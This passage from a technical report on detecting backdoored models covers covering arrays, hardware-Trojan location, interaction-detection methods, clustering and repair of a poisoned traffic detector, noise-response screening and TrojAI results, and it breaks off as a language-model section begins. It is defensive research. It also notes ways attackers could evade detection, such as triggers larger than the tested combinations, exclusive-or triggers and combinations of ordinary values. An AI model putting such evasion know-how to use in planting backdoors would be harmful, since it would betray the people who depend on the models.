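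The method assumes that adding candidates never switches the backdoor off. This assumption fails for an exclusive-or trigger, and it can fail when stickers cover each other or hide the object. Smaller groups make these problems less likely, but they are also less likely to contain the whole trigger. A random tenth of the candidates contains a given pair only one time in 100. A large group of harmless features might also change the label without any trigger, so the tester should run each group on several clean inputs and compare the results with those from an equally large group of features that are unlikely to be triggers. A wrong result misdirects the rest of the search, so borderline tests are worth repeating.

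### When each feature has many values

Candidates that are different values of one field cannot go into the same input. If two fields can each take v values, each test contains exactly one of the v² combinations, so covering them all takes at least v² tests. For two 8-bit fields, that is 256², or 65,536 tests.

Adding more fields requires few extra tests. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2025) describes an early method based on Latin squares, grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column, as in a solved Sudoku. For fields with v possible values each, the method covers every pair of values across up to v + 1 fields in v² tests, if enough compatible squares exist. They do for v = 256, so the same 65,536 tests could cover 257 fields, which have 32,896 pairs of fields and over two billion pairs of values.

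The best way to save tests is to try fewer values per field. In the tabular attacks described earlier, the trigger was usually a value just outside the normal range, so a tester can try just one ordinary value and one such value for each field.

### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a table of tests in which any t columns contain every combination of values at least once. The array below has strength 2 and covers ten features, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent.

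| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the six tests include all four cells of the two-by-two design for all 45 pairs. Each feature is present in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two features have the same three. Two groups of three out of five must overlap, so both features are present together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature also appears at least once without the other, and test 1 has neither. The same construction covers up to 126 features in ten tests and up to 1,716 in 14, so ten tests would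 be enough for every pair among the 121 traffic fields if each had only two values.

If B and H form a joint trigger, only test 3 activates it. But A and I also appear together only in test 3, and so do C and G. The array detects the trigger, but the tester needs further tests to choose among these three pairs. The array's four combinations of B and H being present or absent also can't replace a proper two-by-two test, because the other eight features change from row to row.

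A single test with all ten features present would activate this trigger too, but the array also covers triggers that require one feature to be absent, and it never inserts more than six of the ten at once.

### Software faults and deliberate triggers

Covering arrays became popular in software testing because most faults seem to involve few inputs. *Combinatorial testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has promoted this approach, reports that studies in a range of fields found that one or two interacting factors trigger most failures. Progressively fewer failures need three or more, it reports, and no known failure needs more than six. NIST therefore calls tests of all five-way or six-way combinations "pseudo exhaustive".

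Kampel summarises studies of how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. Of 109 medical device failures with enough detail to analyse, 106 involved only one or two conditions, and the most complex involved four. In a study of 365 bugs in the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, tests covering every four-way combination would have caught over 96%, but both programs also had bugs that required six conditions.

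These observations are about accidental bugs and do not limit what an attacker can do. An attacker who expects tests of all six-way combinations can design a trigger with seven parts. Larger triggers are harder to implant because the model must also learn to ignore incomplete versions, and a seven-part trigger has 126 of them. This gives attackers a reason to prefer small triggers, but it is a much weaker basis for choosing t than decades of bug reports are for ordinary software.

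### Finding Trojans in encryption chips

Hardware security researchers have tested covering arrays directly against deliberate triggers. A hardware Trojan is a small malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos added Trojans to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Each Trojan monitored a few bits of the 128-bit key. When those bits matched a certain pattern, the Trojan switched the circuit between encryption and decryption, so the output was wrong. An attacker who uses eight bits can choose from about 366 trillion combinations of bit positions and values.

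The table compares the number of tests needed to activate every possible trigger of a given length with the number Kampel used to locate one (identify its bits and their values).

| Bits in the trigger | Possible triggers | Tests that activate all of them | Tests used to locate any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 54 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 135 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 346 |
| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 5,921 |
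| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 29,830 |
| 7 | 12.1 trillion | 2,462 | 103,691 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | 595,979 |

In the reported experiments, the 17,544 tests activated each eight-bit Trojan between 43 and 272 times. The sets of 11 and 37 tests seldom activated one, as expected, since they are guaranteed to cover only combinations of two and three bits, respectively.

Random tests activated individual Trojans about as often as the covering arrays did. With 17,544 tests, a random set activated one eight-bit Trojan 71 times, compared with 67 for the covering array. But the random sets missed some patterns that the covering arrays included. Voyiatzis and colleagues found that a set of 11 random tests missed 1,649 two-bit patterns, about 5% of all two-bit patterns. A set of 720 missed 4.3 million six-bit patterns, though this was only about 0.001% of them. An attacker who knew the test set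 in advance could use one of the missing patterns as a trigger. If the tester draws new random tests each time, the attacker cannot predict which patterns they will miss, and the covering array has little practical advantage.

Locating a trigger needs a stronger array. Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022), in *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, presented a simple method, which Kampel's dissertation explains with an example of 11 inputs and 12 tests. The trigger is a 0 in position 1 and a 1 in position 2. Three tests give a wrong output:

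| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failing test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second failing test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third failing test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three failing tests have the same values only in positions 1 and 2, so those values must be the trigger. This method always works if the strength of the array is at least one more than the length of the trigger. For any other position, such an array contains one test with the trigger and a 0 in that position, and another with the trigger and a 1, so the failing tests have only the trigger in common. Of 12 random tests run for comparison, two failed. They matched in seven positions, which left 21 possible pairs.

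Kampel used this method to locate Trojans with triggers of up to eight bits. The calculation after the tests took 0.23 seconds on average for eight-bit triggers. With the same calculation, random test sets of the same size as his arrays failed to locate 12% of two-bit triggers and 0.3% of four-bit triggers. His arrays were also larger than necessary, since 37, 112 and 252 tests would be enough for triggers of two, three and four bits.

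The guarantee holds only if the tester can set all the relevant bits freely and the trigger is a fixed pattern in the current input, no longer than the array allows. To locate the trigger, there must also be only one such pattern, although Kampel describes more complex arrays for triggers that combine patterns with OR. The tester also needs correct outputs for comparison. In *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses*, Simos, Kampel and Kitsos (2022) get these from a trusted implementation of AES. They suggest using covering arrays for triggers up to a chosen length and other hardware tests for longer ones. This makes sense for chips because a longer trigger needs a larger circuit, which physical inspection is more likely to find. Voyiatzis and colleagues leave open whether eight bits is long enough.

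### What does not carry over to neural networks

A neural network has no equivalent of the trusted AES program. AES has one correct output for each input and key, so a single incorrect output proves that something is wrong. The correct output of an image classifier is less certain when half of the candidate stickers cover a photograph. Kampel mentions related work that tested image classifiers with pairs of transformations, such as rotations and changes in brightness, and compared the prediction with the one for the original image. A large difference is a sign of inconsistency, but it could have many causes besides a backdoor.

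This uncertainty affects locating the trigger more than detecting it. The method above keeps only the features that all the failing tests share. If one image receives the target label for an unrelated reason, the tester may discard a real part of the trigger.

The inputs also differ, because the 128 bits of an AES key are known in advance and each is either 0 or 1, while a tester of neural networks has to guess the candidate features. The array guarantees that each combination of the listed candidates appears in a test, but not that the network will respond to it, and it guarantees nothing about triggers outside the list. A Trojan that monitors eight bits ignores the other 120, whereas other features in an image or sentence can weaken a trigger. A covering array is therefore a sensible way to choose combinations to test on a neural network, but a negative result does not prove that the network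 is clean.

### How SPEX finds interactions

Neural networks often return scores, which contain more information than the right-or-wrong result of a chip test. Two methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, use scores to find the interactions behind a model's response to one input. They repeatedly hide a random selection of the input's features (words, sentences or image patches), record the model's score each time, and build a formula that predicts the score based on which features are present. Each term in the formula is a Fourier coefficient, defined earlier, for one set of features.

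With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible coefficients. SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of them are large. It finds these in four steps:

1. Combine eight random patterns in every possible way to make 256 masks, and run the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 sums, each of which adds up a different group of coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain exactly one.
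2. Repeat this with certain features switched in every mask, from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features were switched. The coefficient for the pair B and H, for example, changes sign if the tester switches B alone, but not if the tester switches both.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which features the coefficient belongs to. Kang and colleagues choose the switches from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so the answer can be right even if some of the signs are wrong.
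4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums they appear in, which may leave another one on its own, and repeat.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of masks. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, it uses 55 different switches as well as the original masks, so explaining just one input takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. That is less than a tenth of the number of pairs among 1,000 features, and the settings allow for interactions of up to about five features.

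Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the formula predicted the model's scores on 10,000 new random masks:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − f̂)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f is the model's score, f̂ is the prediction and f̄ is the average score. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores only single features.

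| Task | Size of input | SPEX | Best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but for long inputs a quarter to a half of the variation remains unexplained. For reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, the formula contained 86 terms on average. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse, and that it may still need too many queries for slow or expensive models.

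### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX replaces the specially designed masks with ordinary random ones and trains a much simpler proxy, a set of gradient-boosted trees, to predict the original model's outputs. Each tree applies a series of checks, such as whether word 12 is present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A program can calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly without running the original model again. Butler and colleagues found that keeping about 200 coefficients was enough.

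On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same accuracy. Across four datasets, it was also about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear model without interactions. The inputs had at most 512 features, though, not 1,000. The number of masks was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features, so the longest inputs took 9,216 to 36,864 queries.

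The savings depend on an assumption called hierarchy, that a strong interaction comes with strong effects from smaller sets of the same features. Trees need this because they are built one question at a time, and each question is picked for how much it immediately improves the prediction. Butler and colleagues checked the assumption on 20 inputs. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its set and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. The average was consistently above 80%.

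A joint trigger satisfies this assumption even though its parts, A and B, do almost nothing alone. B is present in half of the random masks, and adding A to those masks activates the backdoor, so the coefficients of a perfect AND trigger are as large for A and B as for the pair. The rates measured for the small patches in the Xplain study give nearly the same result. If 1% of images receive the target label with neither patch, the coefficients are −0.242 and −0.247 for the single patches and 0.235 for the pair. A tree can therefore find either patch first and then the interaction.

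An exclusive-or trigger violates the hierarchy assumption. Both of its single coefficients are 0, so neither feature looks useful for a tree's first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when the trees did badly on an artificial function made of ten five-way interactions with no lower-order effects. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, so it should handle an exclusive-or trigger better, but it uses more queries.

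These calculations suggest that both methods could find a two-part trigger, but neither paper tests a backdoored model. Their accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well they detect rare triggers, because R² is an average over random masks. A trigger with t parts is complete in one mask out of 2ᵗ. With ten parts, that is one in 1,024, and the trigger adds about 0.001 to the variance of a score that runs from 0 to 1. If ordinary features produce a variance of 0.1, a formula that ignored the trigger could still have an R² of 0.99.

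More queries help only up to a point. Among 43,008 random masks, about 42 would contain every part of a ten-part trigger, and about one would contain every part of a 15-part trigger. For triggers this large, it is better to start with all candidates present, so that the trigger works from the beginning, and then find its parts by binary search. With 1,000 candidates, finding each part takes about ten tests, so finding all 15 would take roughly 150, provided that the other candidates do not interfere.

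## How do feature tests become a verdict on a whole model?

A flip rate describes one candidate feature, but a buyer has to accept or reject a whole model. One approach is to find a suspicious feature, confirm its effect and decide what to do with the model. Another is to compute a single score for the model and compare it with the scores of models known to be clean. Høyheim and colleagues' traffic detector study is a good example of the first approach because it covers every step from suspicion to repair.

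### Screening the traffic detector

The detector is a small network with 121 input fields, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. In the scenario, an organisation trains it on a public dataset that an attacker has tampered with, for example by uploading a poisoned copy to Kaggle. The attacker poisons 1% of the records, half from benign traffic and half from malicious traffic. The tester has the model and the poisoned data, but doesn't know which records are poisoned or which fields matter.

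The first step is to calculate how much each field contributes to each prediction:

φⱼ = βⱼ · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value of field j, and βⱼ is the slope of the network's raw output with respect to that field. The hidden layers use ReLU, so each record switches some neurons on and leaves the rest off. While that set of neurons stays fixed, the output is a linear function of the fields, and one gradient calculation gives all 121 slopes. Høyheim and colleagues use the term "active path" for a chain of weights from an input to the output through neurons that are on. They expect a trigger to switch on paths that ordinary records seldom use.

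Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x − 2), where x is a rescaled version of the time-to-live field, and the network multiplies the result by 5 and adds it to the score for "benign". Ordinary records have an x between −1 and 1, so the neuron is off and the field contributes 0. A trigger value of x = 3 turns it on. The slope is now 5, so the contribution is 5 × 3 = 15. This overstates the effect on the score, which is 5 × (3 − 2) = 5, because the contribution leaves out the constant −2. Contributions are therefore better at showing which field matters than how much it matters.

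The second step is to group records with similar contributions. The researchers kept only the records that the detector labelled benign, since the attacker wants malicious traffic to receive that label. They compressed each record's 121 contributions into fewer numbers and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves outliers ungrouped. The largest cluster represents normal behaviour. For every other cluster, they calculated the squared difference between each field's average contribution in that cluster and its average in the largest cluster. The fields with the largest squared differences are the candidates.

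In the first experiment, this produced two clusters, and the highest time to live separated them more than any other field. The values of that field show why:

| Highest time to live | Records in the large cluster | Records in the small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2,363 | 0 |
| 63 | 19,710 | 0 |
| 64 | 16,566 | 0 |
| 66 | 3 | 3,233 |

The third step is the insertion test described at the start of this report. Inserting the value 66 made the detector miss nearly all malicious traffic and raised its accuracy on benign traffic from 99.48% to 99.98%. Both changes occurred because the detector labeled more records "benign", as expected if 66 is a trigger with "benign" as its target label.

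The last step is to repair the network, which needs no retraining. The researchers listed the paths that each cluster used more than 50 times, then set to zero the weights that connect the suspicious field to the first hidden layer along the small cluster's paths. They repeated the whole procedure with a second trigger, which set the highest time to live to 66 and the lowest to 61.

| Accuracy | Before repair, clean | Before repair, with trigger | After repair, clean | After repair, with trigger |
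|---|---|---|---|---|
| One field, malicious traffic | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| One field, benign traffic | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| Two fields, malicious traffic | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |
| Two fields, benign traffic | 99.57% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.96% |

The repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect and barely reduced accuracy. The value 66 still slightly affected the first repaired model, which raised more false alarms on benign traffic when the value was present.

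The TrojAI programme rates repairs by "fidelity", which Reese and colleagues define as the proportional fall in attack success multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that remains. For the first model, attack success fell from 94.81% to 9.09%, and overall clean accuracy rose from 99.29% to 99.30%. The fidelity is (94.81 − 9.09) / 94.81 × 99.30 / 99.29, or 0.90. A perfect repair would hardly score higher, because this detector misses about 9% of malicious records even without a trigger.

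### How strong is this evidence?

The trigger was easy to find, because counting the values in each field would have shown that 66 was out of range without any analysis of the network. A trigger made of ordinary values would be a much better test. In the two-field experiment, the clean records have identical counts of the values 62, 63 and 64 in both fields, which suggests that the highest and lowest values usually agree. An attacker could exploit this by setting the highest to 64 and the lowest to 62, a combination that would be unusual even though each value would look normal on its own.

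Testing an out-of-range value also requires a control, because a network trained without 66 may handle it badly even if nobody has tampered with it. Høyheim and colleagues do not report testing 66 on a network trained on clean data, but they know the cause because they planted the trigger themselves. A tester who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor could insert other unusual values, such as 60, 61 and 65. If they all changed the labels, the detector would probably be unreliable outside its normal range rather than backdoored.

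The method may also need more poisoned data than the 1% poisoning rate suggests. In the first experiment, 3,236 of the 41,875 clustered records (7.7%) had the value 66. The researchers may have used a sample, or HDBSCAN may have discarded many clean records as outliers. Either way, the result does not show that a trigger in 1% of the clustered records would form a visible cluster.

The test set seems to have included few malicious records, since all the accuracy figures for malicious traffic match counts out of 231: 211 correct records give 91.34%, 12 give 5.19%, 210 give 90.91% and 209 give 90.48%. If there were 231 records, the first repair reduced correct detections by one. A sample of that size is more than enough to confirm a fall of 86 percentage points, but not to measure small side effects.

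Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used one synthetic dataset, planted and detected the backdoors themselves, and did not compare their method with others. The method also cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated features, so an analyst has to judge whether the field should matter.

### The missing two-by-two test

In the second experiment, the researchers always inserted the two values together, so the results can't show whether the trigger needs both. They measured the "neither" and "both" cells but not the two cells with a single value. The table shows three possible results for those two cells, each consistent with the measurements. The figures are the share of malicious records that the detector labels benign.

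| Values inserted | If both are needed | If the highest value is enough | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (measured) | 9.09% | 9.09% | 9.09% |
| Highest = 66 only | 9.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest = 61 only | 9.09% | 9.09% | 100% |
| Both (measured) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interaction, in percentage points | +90.91 | 0 | −90.91 |

The interaction could therefore be anything from a strict AND to a strict OR. A strict AND is somewhat doubtful. To make a model require both parts, Huang and colleagues had to include incomplete triggers with correct labels in the training data. The traffic study describes no such examples, so little in its training would have made this network require both values. The first experiment also shows that the value 66 alone is enough to train a backdoor.

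Filling the two cells would take only two more runs over the same malicious records. All four combinations can occur in real traffic, because the highest value never falls below the lowest. A tester should record the raw score as well as the label.

If either value alone can trigger the backdoor, a filter that blocks only records containing both would leave the detector open to attack. The same four combinations are worth retesting after the repair, because Høyheim and colleagues tested the repaired network only with both values present.

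Triggers with more parts may also be harder to find. In the two-field experiment, 430 of the 3,573 triggered records (12%) ended up in the large cluster, compared with three of 3,236 in the first experiment. The trigger fields' contributions were also smaller, and the researchers suspect that their method may be less robust when a trigger uses several fields. An OR trigger could be especially difficult to find, because if either value is enough to make the score level off, the slopes at a record containing both may be close to zero, and the contributions would then be close to zero too.

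### Noise-response curves

Many buyers have no poisoned data to cluster. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, propose a screen for image classifiers that needs no images at all. The tester feeds the network random noise and counts how often it makes a confident prediction:

T = (number of noisy images whose highest softmax score exceeds γ) / (number of noisy images)

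The threshold γ is usually 0.95 or 0.99. The tester repeats the measurement while increasing σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and plots T against σ. In the experiments, the curve rose quickly for backdoored networks and slowly for clean ones. Adding noise to real images gave nearly the same curves as noise alone.

The explanation that Erichson and colleagues offer is that the target class acts as a "sink". As the noise grows, a backdoored network increasingly assigns the images to the target class, and with high confidence. This does not happen with very weak noise. If gᵢ is the slope of a raw score with respect to pixel i, weak noise changes that score by an amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of

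σ · √(Σ gᵢ²)

If a class score has slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two pixels, adding independent noise with σ = 0.1 to each pixel gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. The score is as likely to rise as to fall, so weak noise doesn't shift predictions towards any particular class. Noise shifts them towards the target class only when it is strong enough that the network's response is no longer linear.

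The table gives the results for a 3-by-3 patch trigger, with γ = 0.99. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and images | Noise level σ | T for the clean network | T for backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 3.8% | 55.4–95.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.6% | 89.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.0% | 77.2–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 96.8–99.9% |
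| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.1% | 36.8–99.9% |

Every backdoored network scored far above its clean counterpart. With a watermark as the trigger, all 15 backdoored networks scored 100%. No test took longer than two seconds, while Neural Cleanse can take hours.

These results look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose each noise level after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed. The chosen levels range from 4 to 100, and a buyer with an unfamiliar model would not know which one to use. The researchers also tested only one clean network per combination of architecture and dataset, so the experiments cannot give a false positive rate.

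In another experiment in the same paper, a clean ResNet early in its training also became more confident as the noise increased. This tendency weakened as training continued, so a clean model trained too briefly might look suspicious. To set a threshold, a buyer would need several clean networks with the same architecture and similar training, which are much harder to obtain than random noise.

Erichson and colleagues calculate the slope of every raw score with respect to every pixel of a noisy image, then map the largest slope for each pixel. In their example, the map is brightest in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. A tester could use such a map to choose where to look for a candidate trigger, then confirm it with a paste test.

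### Counterfactual attributions

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes an insertion test run inside the network. The test needs the weights and a few correctly labelled clean images, but no triggered ones. A counterfactual attribution measures how much a neuron contributes to a class the network did not predict, such as "speed limit" when the image shows a stop sign. They hypothesize that the neurons that detect a trigger also respond, though weakly, to ordinary features of the target class, so clean images are enough to find them.

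The method treats each class in turn as the possible target:

1. Run the clean images through the network and calculate how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the suspected target class.
2. Rank the neurons by their average contribution.
3. Starting from the top of the list, set more and more neurons to twice the highest activation in the layer.
4. Record how quickly the accuracy on clean images falls.

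Suppose that three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 0.5 and that their weights for the suspected target class are 0.1, 0.2 and 4. Their contributions are 0.2, 0.2 and 2, so the third neuron ranks first even though it is the least active. Setting it to 4, twice the highest activation, raises its contribution from 2 to 16, which may be enough to change the label. Sikka and colleagues expect a backdoored network's accuracy to collapse after the tester changes only a few neurons, because the trigger depends on so few, and a clean network's accuracy to fall more gradually.

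This gives one accuracy curve per class. A second network, trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored, takes all the curves as input and predicts whether the model is backdoored. It is designed to handle any number of classes in any order, so the same detector can screen a model with five classes and one with 25.

The table shows the AUROC on four collections of models, in which half the models are backdoored. The last three collections come from the TrojAI programme. Cassandra is a rival method that looks for small changes that fool a model on many images at once.

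| Collection | Number of models | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The method clearly outperforms both rival methods only in round 2. Its accuracy also falls as the models become more varied. Round 1 used three architectures, and its triggers were polygons that worked on every class. Rounds 2 and 3 used 23 architectures and added photo filters, as well as triggers that worked on only one or two classes.

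In round 2, the detector did much worse on some backdoors than on others, which a single average score can hide. The AUROC was 0.83 for polygons but 0.65 for filters, which change the whole image. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.55, barely better than chance, when it worked on one. A trigger limited to one class also depends on the object, so exciting the neurons for the pattern may have little effect on images of other objects.

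### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest body of evidence on whole-model verdicts comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. It was divided into rounds, each with its own type of model. Teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen. The results are therefore more trustworthy than those from researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves.

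The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using statistics of their weight matrices, such as the mean, extremes and singular values. It doesn't run the models on any input. Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. This table compares their AUROC in rounds for which Reese and colleagues report both.

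| Models screened | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, randomised setting | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors for Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors for network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The last row is closest to the traffic study. Without poisoned data, both approaches were only moderately good at identifying backdoored traffic models, which shows how much the clustering method benefits from having the trigger in its dataset.

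The results for game-playing agents come from a kind of sensitivity analysis, although Reese and colleagues list it under trigger inversion. The detector measures how small changes in what an agent observes would alter its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In one example, a clean agent had strong negative responses that kept it away from lava, and the backdoored agent did not. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first setting and 0.98 in the randomised one without retuning.

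Most methods did not transfer so easily. A simple linear classifier that used the weights directly scored 0.96 on the programme's first set of object detectors and 0.52 on its second. The first set used two architectures and one dataset, while the second used three architectures and several datasets. Another entry scored 0.93 on the second set, so those backdoors were detectable. The programme also tested detectors from three rounds of image classifiers on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors for round 3 did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's later entries still did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

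Reese and colleagues conclude that a method for images often fails on text, and that adapting to a new kind of model took the teams considerable work. Even within one kind of model, many detectors handled a new architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

### The need for reference models

Weight analysis depends heavily on clean models for comparison. If the suspicious model is a modified version of a public one, the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Subtracting them raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the first set of object detectors. The TrojAI organisers preferred to train models from scratch where they could, partly because this makes weight analysis harder.

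The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different positions. Comparing the weights of such networks one by one is meaningless. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.54 on a collection of digit networks trained from scratch, and sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing them raised this to 0.87. For networks that already had their neurons in matching positions, sorting discarded useful information and in one case lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

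Trigger inversion needs fewer reference models, and Reese and colleagues report that it worked better than weight analysis on networks trained from scratch. However, it takes a lot of computing time. The first object-detection round limited each scan to ten minutes, while several existing scanners took about 50 hours per model. A team at Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising pairs of classes and regions of the image. The quality of the search also matters. In one round of image classifiers, three teams using trigger inversion had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

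Later rounds provided very few reference models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds. A buyer who reads that a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 should therefore check how many labelled models it was trained on and how closely they resemble the one for sale.

### Where feature tests fit

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because no single safeguard is enough. They also advise organisations to set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use. Feature tests would be one part of that work, alongside three other kinds of check:

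| Check | What the tester examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The source of the model and its data, and whether anyone has altered the files | Poisoned data from a source that everyone trusts |
| Weight analysis | The model's weights, compared with those of similar models | Faint changes in a large model, or any change if there is nothing to compare it with |
| Feature tests | Changes in the output when candidate features are present or absent | A trigger that is not among the candidates |
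| Runtime monitoring | Inputs and predictions while the model is in service | A trigger that resembles ordinary input |

It makes sense to check a model's provenance first because this takes little effort. TrojAI considered the threat of an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. Checking the publisher and comparing the file with the original would expose this. A buyer can also compare the network's structure with the published design, since some attacks hide the backdoor in the architecture instead of the weights.

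Weight analysis can quickly rank many models, which leaves more time for feature tests on the suspicious ones. When the organisation must explain its decision, feature tests have an advantage over a classifier trained on weights, which gives only a probability. A feature test gives a specific value that anyone with the model can insert into an input to reproduce the result.

Runtime monitoring can catch triggers that nobody thought to test. For the traffic detector, a rule that flags any time-to-live value outside 62 to 64 would catch both planted triggers. More general filters are less reliable. In a TrojAI round on image classifiers, a filter that compared the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 clean images let about 20% of attacks succeed.

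### Acting on a pass or a fail

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a whole-model screen catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection where half the models are backdoored, as in the TrojAI rounds above, 90% of the flagged models are backdoored. If only one model in 100 is backdoored, the screen flags 108 of every 1,000 models, and only nine of those, or about 8%, are backdoored. An 8% chance justifies testing the model further, but not accusing its supplier.

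A confirmed feature test justifies stronger action. If a value that should be irrelevant moves nearly every malicious record to "benign", the detector is unsafe wherever an attacker can set that value. TrojAI found that models can learn such weaknesses from ordinary data, and the detector is unsafe in that case too. The organisation can reject the model, block inputs that contain the value or repair the network. It could also remove the suspicious records and retrain, although this takes longer and may discard useful data. After a repair, it should repeat the tests, because Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that some of the backdoor may remain.

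A pass supports a much narrower conclusion. If a tester inserts a value into 231 malicious records and no labels change, the true flip rate for that value on similar records is probably below about 1.3%. The result does not apply to other values or to combinations that include this one. For the whole-model screen above, a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, but only if the screen detects the type of trigger in question as well as it detected those in its trials. The counterfactual method's AUROC for triggers limited to one class was 0.55, close to chance, so a pass would be almost no evidence that a model lacks them. A pass therefore supports using a model in a critical role if it is monitored and tested again whenever the supplier changes the weights.

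## How are candidate triggers tested in language models?

A language model generates its answer one token at a time rather than outputting one of a few labels, and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as changed behaviour before calculating a measure like the flip rate. There are also too many candidate triggers to list. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion (32,000³) three-token strings, and Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large.

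### Measuring a change in a passage

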